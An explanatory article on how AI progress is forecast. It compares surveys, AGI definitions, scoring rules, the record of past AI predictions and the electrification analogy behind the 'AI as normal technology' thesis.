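# Forecasting AI progress from trends, expert judgement and history: what these methods can and cannot establish

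## What is being forecast, and from what evidence?

AI forecasting means predicting, usually with probabilities, what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, how widely people will use them, and how they will affect the economy and society. In this young field, AI researchers answer surveys, economists project growth and employment, and research groups measure the systems themselves. Many of the best-known forecasts concern *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system about as capable as people at most cognitive work. There is no agreed definition of AGI, and published dates for it range from the late 2020s to well past 2050.

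Some of that spread exists because forecasters are predicting different things. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026, along with AI specialists, members of the public and *superforecasters* (generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts). The average economist gave a 61% chance that AI would make at least "moderate" progress by 2030. In the moderate scenario, software can do almost any freelance programming job that takes an experienced person five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere human drivers can. Yet the same economists' median forecast for US economic growth was 2.5% a year, compared with 2.4% over the five years to 2025.

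A person can expect AI to be very capable but modestly used, with little effect yet on national output, without contradiction. Karger and colleagues had told all participants that the scenarios described what AI could do, whether or not anyone had adopted it. In a separate answer, the economists expected generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) to assist about 10% of working hours in 2030, up from roughly 3% in 2024.

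### Capability, deployment and transformation

A forecast of *capability* is about whether a system that can do something exists, perhaps only inside the company that built it. *Deployment* means that the system is in wide use, and *transformation* means that it has measurably changed productivity, jobs, security or some other large feature of society. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use this scheme to sort the literature in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study. They observe that computer scientists typically forecast capability and economists typically forecast transformation. So a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, if the effect lags the capability by fifteen years. In American manufacturing the lag was longer, with productivity gains across the sector coming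 two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity.

AI need not be that slow. Cloud software reaches users without anyone rebuilding a factory, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. So far, though, AI use has spread much faster than its economic effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems, with usage above half the population in some countries and probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In a survey of over 5,000 executives cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

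Economists also disagree with one another about growth, and they appear to disagree more about AI's economic effects than about how fast it will advance. Karger and colleagues tested Cunningham's 2025 argument that the disagreement is really about AI capability by splitting up the variance in economists' forecasts of growth in 2030. Differences of opinion about how fast capability will advance accounted for 0.3% of the variance. Differences about what a given level of capability does to the economy accounted for 16%, and nearly all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. The split is a little less clean than it looks, because two economists who pictured different AI systems under the label "rapid progress" would be counted as disagreeing about economics. The questionnaire also displayed past growth figures prominently, which may have pulled answers towards them.

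### What counts as AGI

Some forecasts still conflict after they are sorted by stage. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers about two milestones. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) means that machines, without human help, could do every task at a lower cost and to a higher standard than people can. *Full automation of labour* sets the same standard for every occupation instead of every task. The researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116.

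The forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labour are 69 years apart, but taken as worded they concern the same stage and very nearly the same event, so they conflict. Occupations consist of tasks, so a world with HLMI should already have full automation of labour or be close to it. Sarma and colleagues read the gap as the lag between capability and deployment, describing the later date as one that requires economic deployment. But both questions carried the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Some respondents may have ignored that instruction. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not know what causes it.

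Other definitions of AGI use different criteria. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel whose definition includes a price limit and commercial availability. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set no market conditions and adapt the tests that psychologists use on people. The online forecasting platform Metaculus uses a fixed list of tests, and its forecast dates change as members revise their estimates.

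| Term | Threshold | Physical work? | Date or score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour (Grace and colleagues) | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes | 2116 |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | On sale; beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation; costs at most five times as much as human labour | No | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
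| AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Matches a well-educated adult in ten cognitive domains | No | No date; GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025 |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Passes a list of tests, including a conversation test and school mathematics | No | September 2027 |
| General AI (Metaculus) | Passes a harder list, including robotics | Yes | November 2030 |

Two lists of tests on one platform give dates three years apart, so the wording clearly matters, but it cannot explain all the differences between forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves out physical work, which HLMI includes, yet its panel of experts gave a later date than the AI researchers had. The two forecasts also came from different people in different years.

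Definitions also suit different purposes. Hendrycks and colleagues weight their ten domains equally, and GPT-5 scored zero on one of them, the long-term storage of new memories. They state that their score does not directly predict automation or economic diffusion. A system could upend the software industry and still score far below 100%. By contrast, some forecasters try to date *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. That is a forecast about society, and AI capability is only one of the factors involved.

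Each date in the table is a *median forecast*, the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, but the sources calculated it differently. Grace and colleagues asked each person for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve to them, averaged everyone's curves, and took the year when the average crossed 50%, which was 2047. The same averaged curve reached 10% by 2027, so a 2047 median does not rule out a much earlier date. The Forecasting Research Institute instead took the middle answer among its panellists. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and gave 2050 as the median date assuming that happens. Someone with those views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. On the same assumption, the experts gave 75% by 2065, so that person's overall chance would reach 50% some time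 between 2050 and 2065.

### Three sources of evidence

Historical comparison starts from a *reference class*, the set of past cases to which the new case is assumed to belong. The *base rate* is how often some outcome occurred in that class. As an invented example, if 4 of 40 earlier technologies had raised national growth by a full percentage point within twenty years, the base rate, and the opening estimate for AI, would be 10%. The result can also be a length of time, such as the lag of decades before factories profited from electricity. These estimates depend on the assumption that AI belongs in the class. If AI is classed with electrification, 2.5% growth looks sensible, but if it is classed with software that spreads over the internet, the expected lag is shorter. The historical record does not establish which classification is correct.

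Trend extrapolation starts from a series of dated measurements. In AI these are mostly scores on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and estimates of *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The forecaster fits a curve to the measurements and extends it to some level of interest. If a quantity is Q today and doubles every d months, it reaches a level L after d × log₂(L/Q) months, so a 32-fold rise takes five doublings. Many forecasters also use a *scaling law*, a fitted equation that relates a model's error to its training compute C, often in the form error = a × C⁻ᵇ. If b is 0.05, ten times the compute lowers the error by about 11%.

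An equation of that sort contains no dates, so to forecast one, the forecaster must add a second trend for how fast compute will grow, and some reason to think that a given level of error corresponds to a skill people care about. All extrapolation likewise assumes that whatever drove the curve will keep driving it, and that reaching a certain point on the graph means the event in question has happened.

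Forecasting by expert judgement means asking people an exactly worded question and combining the probabilities or dates they give. AI researchers know the technology, but Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents may lack general skill at forecasting. Superforecasters have that skill, but they earned their reputation on questions that mostly resolved soon. Relying on either group means assuming that its members' knowledge or demonstrated skill applies to the question being asked.

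In practice, forecasters combine these methods. An economist who forecasts 2.5% has usually looked at a base rate first, and anyone who extends a compute trend until it matches the human brain has to make a judgement about how much compute the brain uses.

### How to score a probability

A single outcome can't prove an 80% forecast wrong, so a fair test needs many forecasts and a rule for scoring them. The usual rule for yes-or-no questions is the *Brier score*, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst possible. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

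Suppose the question is whether any AI system will pass 90% on a certain benchmark by the end of the year. Ana says 80% and Ben says 50%. Each is scored by squared error, so lower is better. If a system passes, Ana scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and Ben scores 0.25. If none does, Ana scores 0.64 and Ben still scores 0.25. If the true chance was 80%, Ana's expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, which is better than Ben's. But Ben will still score better one time in five, so a single question can't show who is the better forecaster. Even if Ana always gave the true probability and Ben always said 50%, it would take nearly 30 independent questions like this one before her expected lead was twice its standard error, the usual rough bar for ruling out luck.

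If a forecaster gives probability p to an event whose true chance is q, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Forecasters can't reduce the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q, so they do best by stating what they actually believe. Statisticians call such a score *proper*. MacKay (2025) points out in *Who has the best probabilities?* that giving a prize only to the winner destroys this property, because people in second or third place then gain by exaggerating.

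A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance occur. Calibration alone does not make forecasts accurate. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes two events with true chances of 90% and 10%. Someone who gives both a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, since on average half of them happen, and can expect a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). Someone who misses each true chance by ten points is worse calibrated but can expect a score of 0.10. The first forecaster lacks what MacKay calls resolution, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

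Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. A forecaster who always gives the 5% base rate for rare events will average 0.0475, while one who always gives 50% on coin-flip questions will average 0.25. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns against this kind of comparison. A low Brier score on AI questions is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many questions resolved and how hard they were. HLMI forecasts cannot be scored because none of them has resolved.

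### Four kinds of claim

What a method can establish depends on the kind of claim. Descriptions of the past are the easiest to establish. For example, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57% on the test that Hendrycks and colleagues devised, which is false only if the measurement is bad. Explaining the past is harder. Compute and data increased while algorithms improved, so the scores alone cannot show how much each contributed. Separating their effects requires experiments, or cases in which one input changed and the others stayed the same.

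Predicting the near future is harder still, but forecasters soon learn whether they were right. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete by the end of the year. With enough questions like this, forecasters build a track record. They can sometimes extrapolate a steady trend for a year or two without understanding what causes it, but they can't tell from the trend alone when it will change.

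Predicting when an unprecedented event will happen is the hardest. People dispute which reference class applies, the trend must be extended far beyond its data, no expert has a record of predicting similar events, and people must still agree on the definition when the event occurs. One sentence can easily combine all four kinds of claim, as in "Benchmark scores have climbed steadily, because companies bought more computing power, so they will climb again next year, and AGI will arrive in 2032." Accepting the first three claims does not by itself give a reader any reason to believe the 2032 date.

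## How did predictions about AI before 2020 turn out?

Researchers have been predicting when human-level AI would arrive since the 1950s, and many of the predicted dates have passed. Muehlhauser (2016), writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, read the best-known early predictions in their original context. Lighthill (1972) assessed the field as a sceptical outsider in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey for Britain's Science Research Council, and described the hopes that researchers had expressed in letters to him.

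| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | A program beat the champion in 1997 |
| I. J. Good, 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain" | 1972–1989 | Missed |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do "any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Missed |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" | Within a generation | Missed |
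| Lighthill's correspondents, 1972 | An all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge is possible | 1980s | Missed |
| Lighthill's correspondents, 1972 | Machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence | 2000 | Missed |
| Lighthill, 1972 | No highly general system that learns and handles a large body of knowledge | 2000 | Correct |

### The optimists

Simon and Newell's chess prediction came true thirty years late, and the event meant less than people had expected. Some early researchers thought that a program able to play great chess would contain the core of human intelligence. As late as 1976, the mathematician Good wrote that a grandmaster-strength program would bring people "within an ace" of a superhuman machine (quoted in *When Will AI Be Created?*, a 2013 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI). But Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov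 in 1997, could only play chess. Simon and Newell also predicted that within ten years a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Nobody can score this prediction because they did not say which critics, or how many, would have to accept the music.

Good was unusual in stating a margin of error, but his 1959 and 1970 ranges were both too narrow. In 1959 he estimated 20 years, within a factor of 1.5 (13 to 30 years). By 1970 he had moved his estimate to 1994, plus or minus ten years.

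Writers often date Simon's line about "any work that a man can do" to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. He also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. This is only partly convincing, because comparative advantage depends on relative costs, so people could keep some jobs even if machines were able to do all of them. Simon seems to have made one forecast about what machines would be able to do, which failed, and a more cautious one about where they would be used.

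The most extreme quotation of the period may not be genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky, an AI pioneer at MIT, as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this. The article also said that a robot called Shakey could roam the Moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor, and it gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. Minsky's 1967 statement is more reliable evidence because he published it himself.

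Even the genuine quotations may not represent the field's views. Most early AI papers contain no timeline, and Muehlhauser suspects that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, one whose individual components had no easily described function. Two years later he called machines smarter than people "a long way in the future". John Pierce of Bell Labs debated Minsky and John McCarthy, another AI pioneer, at a panel in 1961 and replied that he was "not at all converted".

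It is also doubtful that every generation of researchers has promised human-level AI in twenty years. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about *expert systems*, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task such as configuring computer orders. The forecasts that Muehlhauser examined include only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated computing power.

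The best evidence of ordinary opinion is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field, which Michie (1973) reported in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. They were asked how long it would take to build a system with adult human intelligence. Nobody chose five years and one person chose ten. According to the counts in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, 16 chose 20 years, 20 chose 50 years, and 26 chose more than 50 years. So 17 of the 63 who answered this question, or 27%, had been proved wrong by 1992.

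The 50 years ended in 2022. In 2025, GPT-5 still scored far below a well-educated adult on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. By that measure the largest group, the 26 who said more than 50 years, were right. Theirs was also the easiest answer to get right, because it covered any date after 2022. The poll apparently offered no option between 20 and 50 years. *Michie Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, notes that little is known about the poll's method. Michie himself wrote that such predictions lacked an objective basis.

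### Sceptics who were right, and sceptics who were wrong

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's methods in a 1965 report for RAND, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". Muehlhauser had expected to find the report weak, but came to think that Dreyfus was largely correct about the AI of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer", but elsewhere in the report he made clear that he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the time, which relied on explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Those methods did fall far short of general intelligence. Read literally, however, many of his statements are wrong, because digital computers can now hold conversations and write software.

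Lighthill was right that general systems would not arrive in the twentieth century. His main reason was the *combinatorial explosion*, in which the number of ways to combine the items in a store of knowledge grows so quickly with its size that a faster computer barely helps. His predictions about particular tasks were less accurate. He thought handwriting recognition was "completely out of reach" and saw poor prospects for translation programs versatile enough to be worth selling. By the late 1990s banks and post offices were using machines to read handwriting, and by the 2010s hundreds of millions of people were using online translation. Lighthill attached no dates to these judgements, so a defender could say that he was only describing the 1970s, but the same defence is available to optimists who set no deadline.

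People close to the work have also been too pessimistic. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, David Levy asked participants when a program would defeat the human world champion. Of the 43 answers that MIRI reports, one was correct (1997), 13 were too early (between 1992 and 1995), and 29 were too late. Eleven people said 2010 or later, and one said it would never happen. Computer chess had been improving steadily for two decades, and forecasters who extended the trend, such as Ray Kurzweil in 1990, were almost exactly right.

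Some forecasts from the 2010s put AI milestones too early or too late. According to a comparison in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, AI systems could write simple sorting programs in Python in 2021, five years earlier than forecast. But no system could yet fold laundry as well as the best humans, which had been forecast for mid-2021. Progress in language models then surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence.

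### The 95 timeline predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of a large set of such predictions. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) had searched the literature back to 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, the year given a 50% probability if there was one, and the median member's date for a group of experts. He did not adjust the dates of predictions about systems slightly below or well above human level.

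The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. Many must have been badly wrong, since when two predictions are fifty years apart, at least one is off by 25 years or more. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a joke known as the Maes-Garreau law, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so the law seems to be false.

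Two other findings became famous: that predictions cluster at 15 to 25 years ahead, and that experts' predictions look just like everyone else's. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years after they were made, as were 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%).

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was based on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the data had no column for expertise. The comparison instead used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" or on something else, such as a model or a philosophical argument. An expert who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and Kurzweil and Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was a mistake.

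Armstrong also regrouped the predictions by the predictor's field. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people who were neither researchers nor futurists. In that last group, half the predictions were for more than 75 years ahead. People who expect AGI soon are presumably more likely to choose to work on it, so these differences do not show that AGI researchers know more.

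The data are also thin. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* contains 65 predictions, after the group removed duplicates, survey averages, repeated predictions by the same person and some entries that were not about general AI, and added a few others. By Muehlhauser's count, 46 of the 65 came from three sources: five early AI scientists, 18 futurists from a close-knit circle that formed in the 1990s, and 23 people interviewed by one man in 2011 and 2012. Most volunteered their views in public, and people who did so named dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people did in surveys.

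The clustering of predictions around 20 years is weak evidence of bad faith. Forecasters are usually accused of choosing a date near enough to be exciting but too distant to embarrass them during their careers, but an honest forecaster can also keep giving the same number. If AI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year, the median wait is always about 20 years, so "20 years" is the right answer in both 1960 and 1990. A forecaster with this view would have seen a one-in-eight chance that AI still hadn't arrived after 60 years. Long waits should eventually make such a forecaster lower the 3.4%, but repeating the same answer is not in itself a sign of carelessness.

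Armstrong and Sotala also noted that the 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest, and inferred that recent predictions probably shared their flaws. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this does not follow. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. If there is still no AI at the end of 2010, all three sets of ten-year predictions have failed, but only two sets of twenty-year predictions and one set of thirty-year predictions. Ten-year predictions then make up half of the failures but only a third of all the predictions. Because shorter-term predictions fail first, a list of failures will normally look more optimistic than the full list even when forecasters have not changed.

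AI Impacts compared predictions made before and after 2000 and found that they were for a similar number of years ahead. But all six predictions from before 1980 were for less than the overall median of 30 years ahead, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. The earliest public forecasters were therefore probably unusually optimistic, though this conclusion rests on only six statements, and the larger group in Michie's poll did not share their optimism.

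### Long-range forecasts in other fields

Human-level AI is a single event, so other technologies might offer a better test of how well people forecast over decades. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for studies that had scored large collections of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. He found only a few, including Albright (2002) and Kott and Perconti (2018), and commissioned another from Mullins. He concluded that it is hard to learn much of value from any of them.

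Vague wording is one reason old forecasts are hard to score. A 1964 forecast in the Mullins study predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". A chess computer might count as such a machine, or nothing that existed in 2000 might. Suppose that a list of 100 forecasts contains 40 that are clearly true, 30 that are clearly false and 30 that could be read either way. The hit rate is 70% if a lenient scorer accepts the unclear ones, 40% if a strict scorer rejects them, and 57% if the scorer leaves them out.

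Even when a forecast is precise, whether it counts as correct can depend on how it is scored. A 1972 forecast put atmospheric carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million in 2000, and a 1980 forecast put world population that year at 6.35 billion. The actual figures were about 370 parts per million and a little over 6.1 billion people, so both forecasts count as correct only if the scorer allows some error, such as 5%. A 1977 forecast put the average fuel economy of American cars in 2000 at 27 to 29 miles per gallon. That was right for new cars, but the average for all cars on the road was about 22.

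A hit rate also needs a baseline. A straight line through measurements from the ten years before 1972 would have predicted about 353 parts per million of carbon dioxide, so the forecast of 380 was better than the simplest alternative. Muehlhauser found that such comparisons are rarely possible for old forecasts. Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration.

Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, published in 2005, avoided most of these problems. He gave his forecasters fixed sets of answers, which let him compare their accuracy with random guessing. But few of the ten-year forecasts had come due by then, so his "long-term" results mostly cover three to five years. Accuracy fell towards chance over that period, though by less than Muehlhauser had expected from how people cite the finding.

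### Does a record of failure mean that AI is far away?

Until human-level AI exists, a prediction that it will arrive by some date can only fail or remain open. The record in 2026 would therefore show only failures whether human-level AI was going to arrive in 2028 or in 2200. This weakens the common argument that current predictions will fail because past ones always have. Levy's chess poll shows how misleading such a record can be. By the end of 1996, the only participants whose dates had passed were the 13 who had named 1992 to 1995, and all 13 were wrong, yet a computer beat the world champion in a match in May 1997.

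The record supports wide error bars. Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. In 1989, eight years before it happened, specialists' estimates ranged from three years to 67 years or never. Good's margin of error was too narrow even after he revised his predicted date.

Widening a forecast's error bars can make both very early and very late arrival of AI more likely without changing the median. Suppose a forecaster's median is 20 years from now, and the forecaster adopts Good's margin as an 80% range, which runs from 13 to 30 years. Widening the margin to a factor of four, as in Simon and Newell's error on chess, changes the range to 5 to 80 years. If the remaining 20% is split evenly, the chance of AI within five years rises from almost none to 10%, and there is also a 10% chance that it takes more than 80 years.

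In 2013 MIRI drew a similar lesson, arguing that nobody should be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away. A forecaster today might reasonably be more confident because there is now much more evidence about AI itself, but the old predictions can't justify extra confidence in either direction.

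## What can a comparison with an earlier technology show?

People who distrust predictions about AI can look at earlier technologies instead. Some note that electricity took decades to raise factory productivity, and expect AI to take about as long. Others note that economic growth sped up enormously during the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and expect AI to speed it up again. Both groups have the history roughly right, but it leads them to very different forecasts.

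### What makes an analogy a good argument

An argument by analogy compares a well-understood case, the *source*, with a new case, the *target*. Because the two share some features, the arguer concludes that the target probably has a further feature of the source too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of the philosopher Thomas Reid, who noted in 1785 that other planets orbit the Sun and turn on an axis, as the Earth does, and thought it reasonable to suppose that they too have living creatures.

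Adding up similarities is a poor way to judge such arguments. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, and "is the same length as", applied to line segments, obey the same logical rules. But nobody would conclude that equal line segments flock together because swans of the same colour do, since the shared rules have nothing to do with why swans flock.

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse set two conditions for arguing by analogy from a source (here, the earlier technology) to a target (AI). The features they share must be causally connected, in the source, to the feature being projected, and the target must not lack any property or cause that was essential in the source. The causal requirement is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and guessed correctly that metal points would attract lightning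 too, although he knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to points. Paul Bartha's 2010 test allows other kinds of connection. The arguer explains exactly how the shared features led to the outcome in the source, then checks whether the target lacks anything on which that explanation depended.

John Norton, another philosopher of science, thinks that no general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones, and Bartha (2020) agrees that there is no universal formula. Norton thinks each analogy depends on particular facts. For example, Galileo could infer mountains on the Moon from points of light beyond the edge of the sunlit part because light and shadow work the same way there as on Earth. If someone compared AI with electricity, all three philosophers would ask, in much the same way, why electricity was slow and whether that reason applies to AI.

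How much historical evidence a comparison needs depends on its purpose. A single case can prove that something is possible or suggest a mechanism, a causal explanation to look for in AI. Taking a rate from history, such as a lag of 35 years, requires many cases or a good reason to think that the same factors will set the pace again. People also use historical cases as rhetoric, as when they call AI "the new electricity", which makes it sound important but gives no evidence about it.

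### Why electric factories took decades to pay off

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Two years later the economic historian Paul David, in *Computer and Dynamo*, compared the computer with the dynamo, a machine that generates electric current. Economists were puzzled by how much productivity growth had slowed. US *total factor productivity* (output relative to labour and capital combined) grew by about 1.4% a year from 1929 to 1966 and by 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989, according to David's *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000).

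Factories had experienced a similar delay with electric motors. Devine (1983) calculated that steam engines supplied around 80% of factories' mechanical power in 1900, and that electric motors supplied about 78% in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for some three decades before the First World War, and by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

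David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the delay to how factories used power. In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Owners who bought electric motors at first used them to turn sections of the same shafting, called group drive, and kept the building and layout as they were. The larger gains came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with machines arranged in the order of the work, and a change in one department no longer stopped the whole plant.

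Unit drive worked best in a new factory, and owners had little reason to scrap an old one that still ran. Electricity from regional utilities did not become much cheaper until about 1914 to 1917. When investment boomed in the 1920s, firms built new factories designed for unit drive.

The pattern of the surge fits this explanation. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major manufacturing industries, as one would expect from a common cause. Capital per unit of output had risen in every industry group from 1899 to 1909, but it fell in 15 of 17 during the 1920s, and capital productivity improved along with electrification. But mass immigration had just ended, and the real hourly wage in industry was 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years before, so employers had new reasons to organise labour well. David and Wright attribute the surge to both changes, so it is hard to say how much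 electrification alone would have raised productivity.

British factories electrified later than American ones but faster, and had caught up by the end of the 1930s. Manufacturing productivity growth rose in Britain too, from 0.6% a year before 1913 to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937, and capital per unit of output fell in every group of industries. The mechanism seems to have worked in both countries. But annual productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points in Britain and by more than four in the United States, so the American figures would have been a poor basis for forecasting even the effect of electrification in Britain.

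*Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of individual plants in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, found large productivity gains at factories that adopted electricity, while limited finance and infrastructure held back adoption at others. If adopters gained quickly, much of the national delay in productivity gains came from the time factories took to get electricity rather than to learn to use it. A technology that costs little to adopt might then raise productivity sooner.

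Computers in the late 1980s had spread about as far as factory electrification had by 1900, and at a similar pace, but David and Wright thought such resemblances were probably coincidence. In their view, the history of the dynamo showed that it was too early to be disappointed with computers, but not whether or when a surge in productivity would come.

US productivity growth did pick up in about 1995, so David had been right not to dismiss computers. But it slowed again after about 2004, whereas the 1920s surge had begun an era of high growth that lasted into the 1970s. Anyone who expected computers to match that era would have been badly wrong.

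### The argument that AI will spread slowly

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, have made the best-known recent use of the dynamo comparison. In his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, based on their 2025 essay of the same name, Narayanan uses factory electrification as the main analogy and says that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". They put AI in the same class as electricity, so by "normal" they do not mean minor.

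Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, divide the path from invention to effect into four stages. Developers create a capability, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. They argue that each stage has its own limits on speed, and that better AI does little to speed up the later stages. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks are widely recognised. Because they accept that AI may keep improving fast, they say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis. The thesis therefore has to be tested against evidence about adoption and its effects.

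They also draw on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) compares leading economies in three industrial revolutions. Ding argues that countries pulled ahead by spreading a general technology through many industries, which took decades and required many ordinary engineers. David and Wright's comparison supports his point about skills. American high schools supplied workers who were easy to train for electrified factories, while Britain let apprenticeships decline without replacing them. These cases are better evidence about which countries gain from a technology than about how long AI will take to spread.

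*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too easily from gradual impact to the conclusion that AI belongs with past technologies. We can settle this by checking whether each cause of the dynamo's delay also applies to AI. Old factory buildings caused much of the delay, whereas AI runs on computers and phones that people already own. Factories also had to wait for cheap power, whereas a firm can already try a leading AI system for the price of a subscription. The need to reorganise work does apply to AI. A hospital that adds AI to an unchanged procedure is doing roughly what a factory owner did with group drive.

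Sarma and colleagues set out the reply that AI might shorten even that stage. A capable system could write the software that connects it to a company's records, teach the staff, and propose a better procedure, whereas no dynamo could redesign a factory. By Bartha's test this is a serious disanalogy, but it affects only delays that consist of work AI can do. An AI system cannot license itself to practise medicine or take on legal liability, and Narayanan and Kapoor think such external limits are the ones that matter.

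Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay also made the stronger claim that each round of progress in AI must wait until people widely use the previous round. This would slow improvements in capability as well as deployment. *Lab vs. Life* examines this claim. Some people disagree with it because they expect a superhuman AI programmer to have general skills that let it advance in other fields with little feedback from users. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better ones.

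### What the adoption data show so far

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI has spread faster among working-age Americans than the internet or the personal computer did, measured by the share who used each at similar times after it first reached a mass market. It also puts reported use in American industry at 18% in the information sector and 1.4% in construction and agriculture. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) found that only about 7% of US firms were using AI and that about 11% planned to start soon.

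Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access is not the same as use. In Narayanan's figures, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

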